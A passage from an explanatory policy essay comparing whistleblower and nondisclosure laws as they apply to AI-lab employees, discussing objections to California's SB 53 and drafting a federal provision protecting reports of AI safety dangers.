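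| Labor Code 232.5 | Promises not to discuss working conditions | Disclosing working conditions, but not proprietary information | Anyone | Employees | Lawsuit |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Waivers of the bill's rights, including by arbitration | Reporting an AI-related violation, a neglected danger or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people at the company | Employees and contractors, current and former | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
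| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Agreements that impede reports to the SEC | Reporting a possible securities violation | The SEC | Anyone | None in the rule, but the Dodd-Frank Act gives reinstatement and double back pay |
| Speak Out Act | Gag terms signed before the dispute | Speaking about sexual harassment or assault | Anyone | Anyone who signed such a term | None |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | None, but it removes trade-secret liability | Reporting a suspected violation of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Anyone | None |
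| UK Section 43J | Agreements that prevent protected disclosures | Reporting a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger, among other things | Employer, regulators, and the press under strict conditions | Workers, including some contractors | Uncapped compensation |
| EU directive | Waivers of its protections | Reporting a breach of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, and the public under conditions | Staff, contractors, job applicants, former staff | Set by each member state |

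### Employers' objections

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, while TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. These positions concern the whole bill and don't show what each group thought of its whistleblower rules, but employers have two serious objections to such rules.

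One objection to these laws is that employees could use them to give away trade secrets. Supporters usually reply that the laws limit who may receive a report. Telling a regulator a trade secret doesn't give it to a competitor, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general must also strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing a report to another agency.

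This reply is good but incomplete. A government office can leak or be hacked, and a report on how a model helps design a pathogen would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill expressly limits how much an employee may disclose. The EU directive handles this better because it lifts confidentiality only for information that the person reporting reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach.

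The other objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague. A lab can't easily tell in advance which complaints the law protects, and an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could present an ordinary technical disagreement as a danger to the public.

Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Bullock and Arnold point to a similar protection for railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. These precedents are reassuring, but experts agree much less about what makes an AI model dangerous than about what makes a railroad dangerous.

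SB 53's figures have the same problem, though they look more precise, because nobody can calculate whether a model would contribute to 40 deaths or 60. So a strict threshold mainly gives the lab something else to dispute. A better test seems to be whether someone with the employee's knowledge could reasonably believe the danger was serious. A lab can still discipline her for poor work if it has evidence that it would have done so without her report.

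### A version of Section 3 for safety reports

A federal provision modeled on Section 3 might read:

> A promise is contrary to the public policy of the United States to the extent that it would prevent or penalize reporting to a public authority or a manager what the speaker reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to the public from an AI system. No court or arbitrator may enforce such a promise or accept its breach as a reason to withhold pay or equity.

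Such a law would apply in state courts and arbitration, which Section 3 doesn't cover. It would also stop a lab from canceling an employee's equity and then citing her broken promise when she sued.

A lone engineer might send a federal agency test results showing that a model gives substantial help with making a pathogen, even though her lab has broken no law. Section 3 itself would probably not protect her, because she acted alone and for the public. The new provision would defeat a claim that she broke her nondisclosure agreement. But the lab could still fire her, and it could sue her under trade-secret law because the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law. To prevent both, Congress would have to add a ban on retaliation like the one in Grassley's bill and extend the immunity to reports of danger.

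The provision would not protect a former researcher who tells a journalist, using only public facts, that the lab is reckless, because a journalist is neither a public authority nor a manager. The limit on recipients makes sense for confidential information but not for criticism that reveals no secrets. Congress could fix this by making non-disparagement clauses unenforceable against any honest statement about AI safety, whoever hears it, much as the Speak Out Act does for harassment.

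The provision also would not protect an employee who sends details of an unreleased model's design to an independent researcher for a second opinion on its risks. This exclusion is probably right, because the lab can't control what the researcher does with the details, and the employee could have gone to an agency. The exclusion would be harder to justify if the recipient were an evaluator the lab had already hired to examine the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license organizations to assess the largest developers, and these organizations would have access to unredacted records. If Congress added them to the list of recipients, the provision would protect an employee who told them what the lab had left out.
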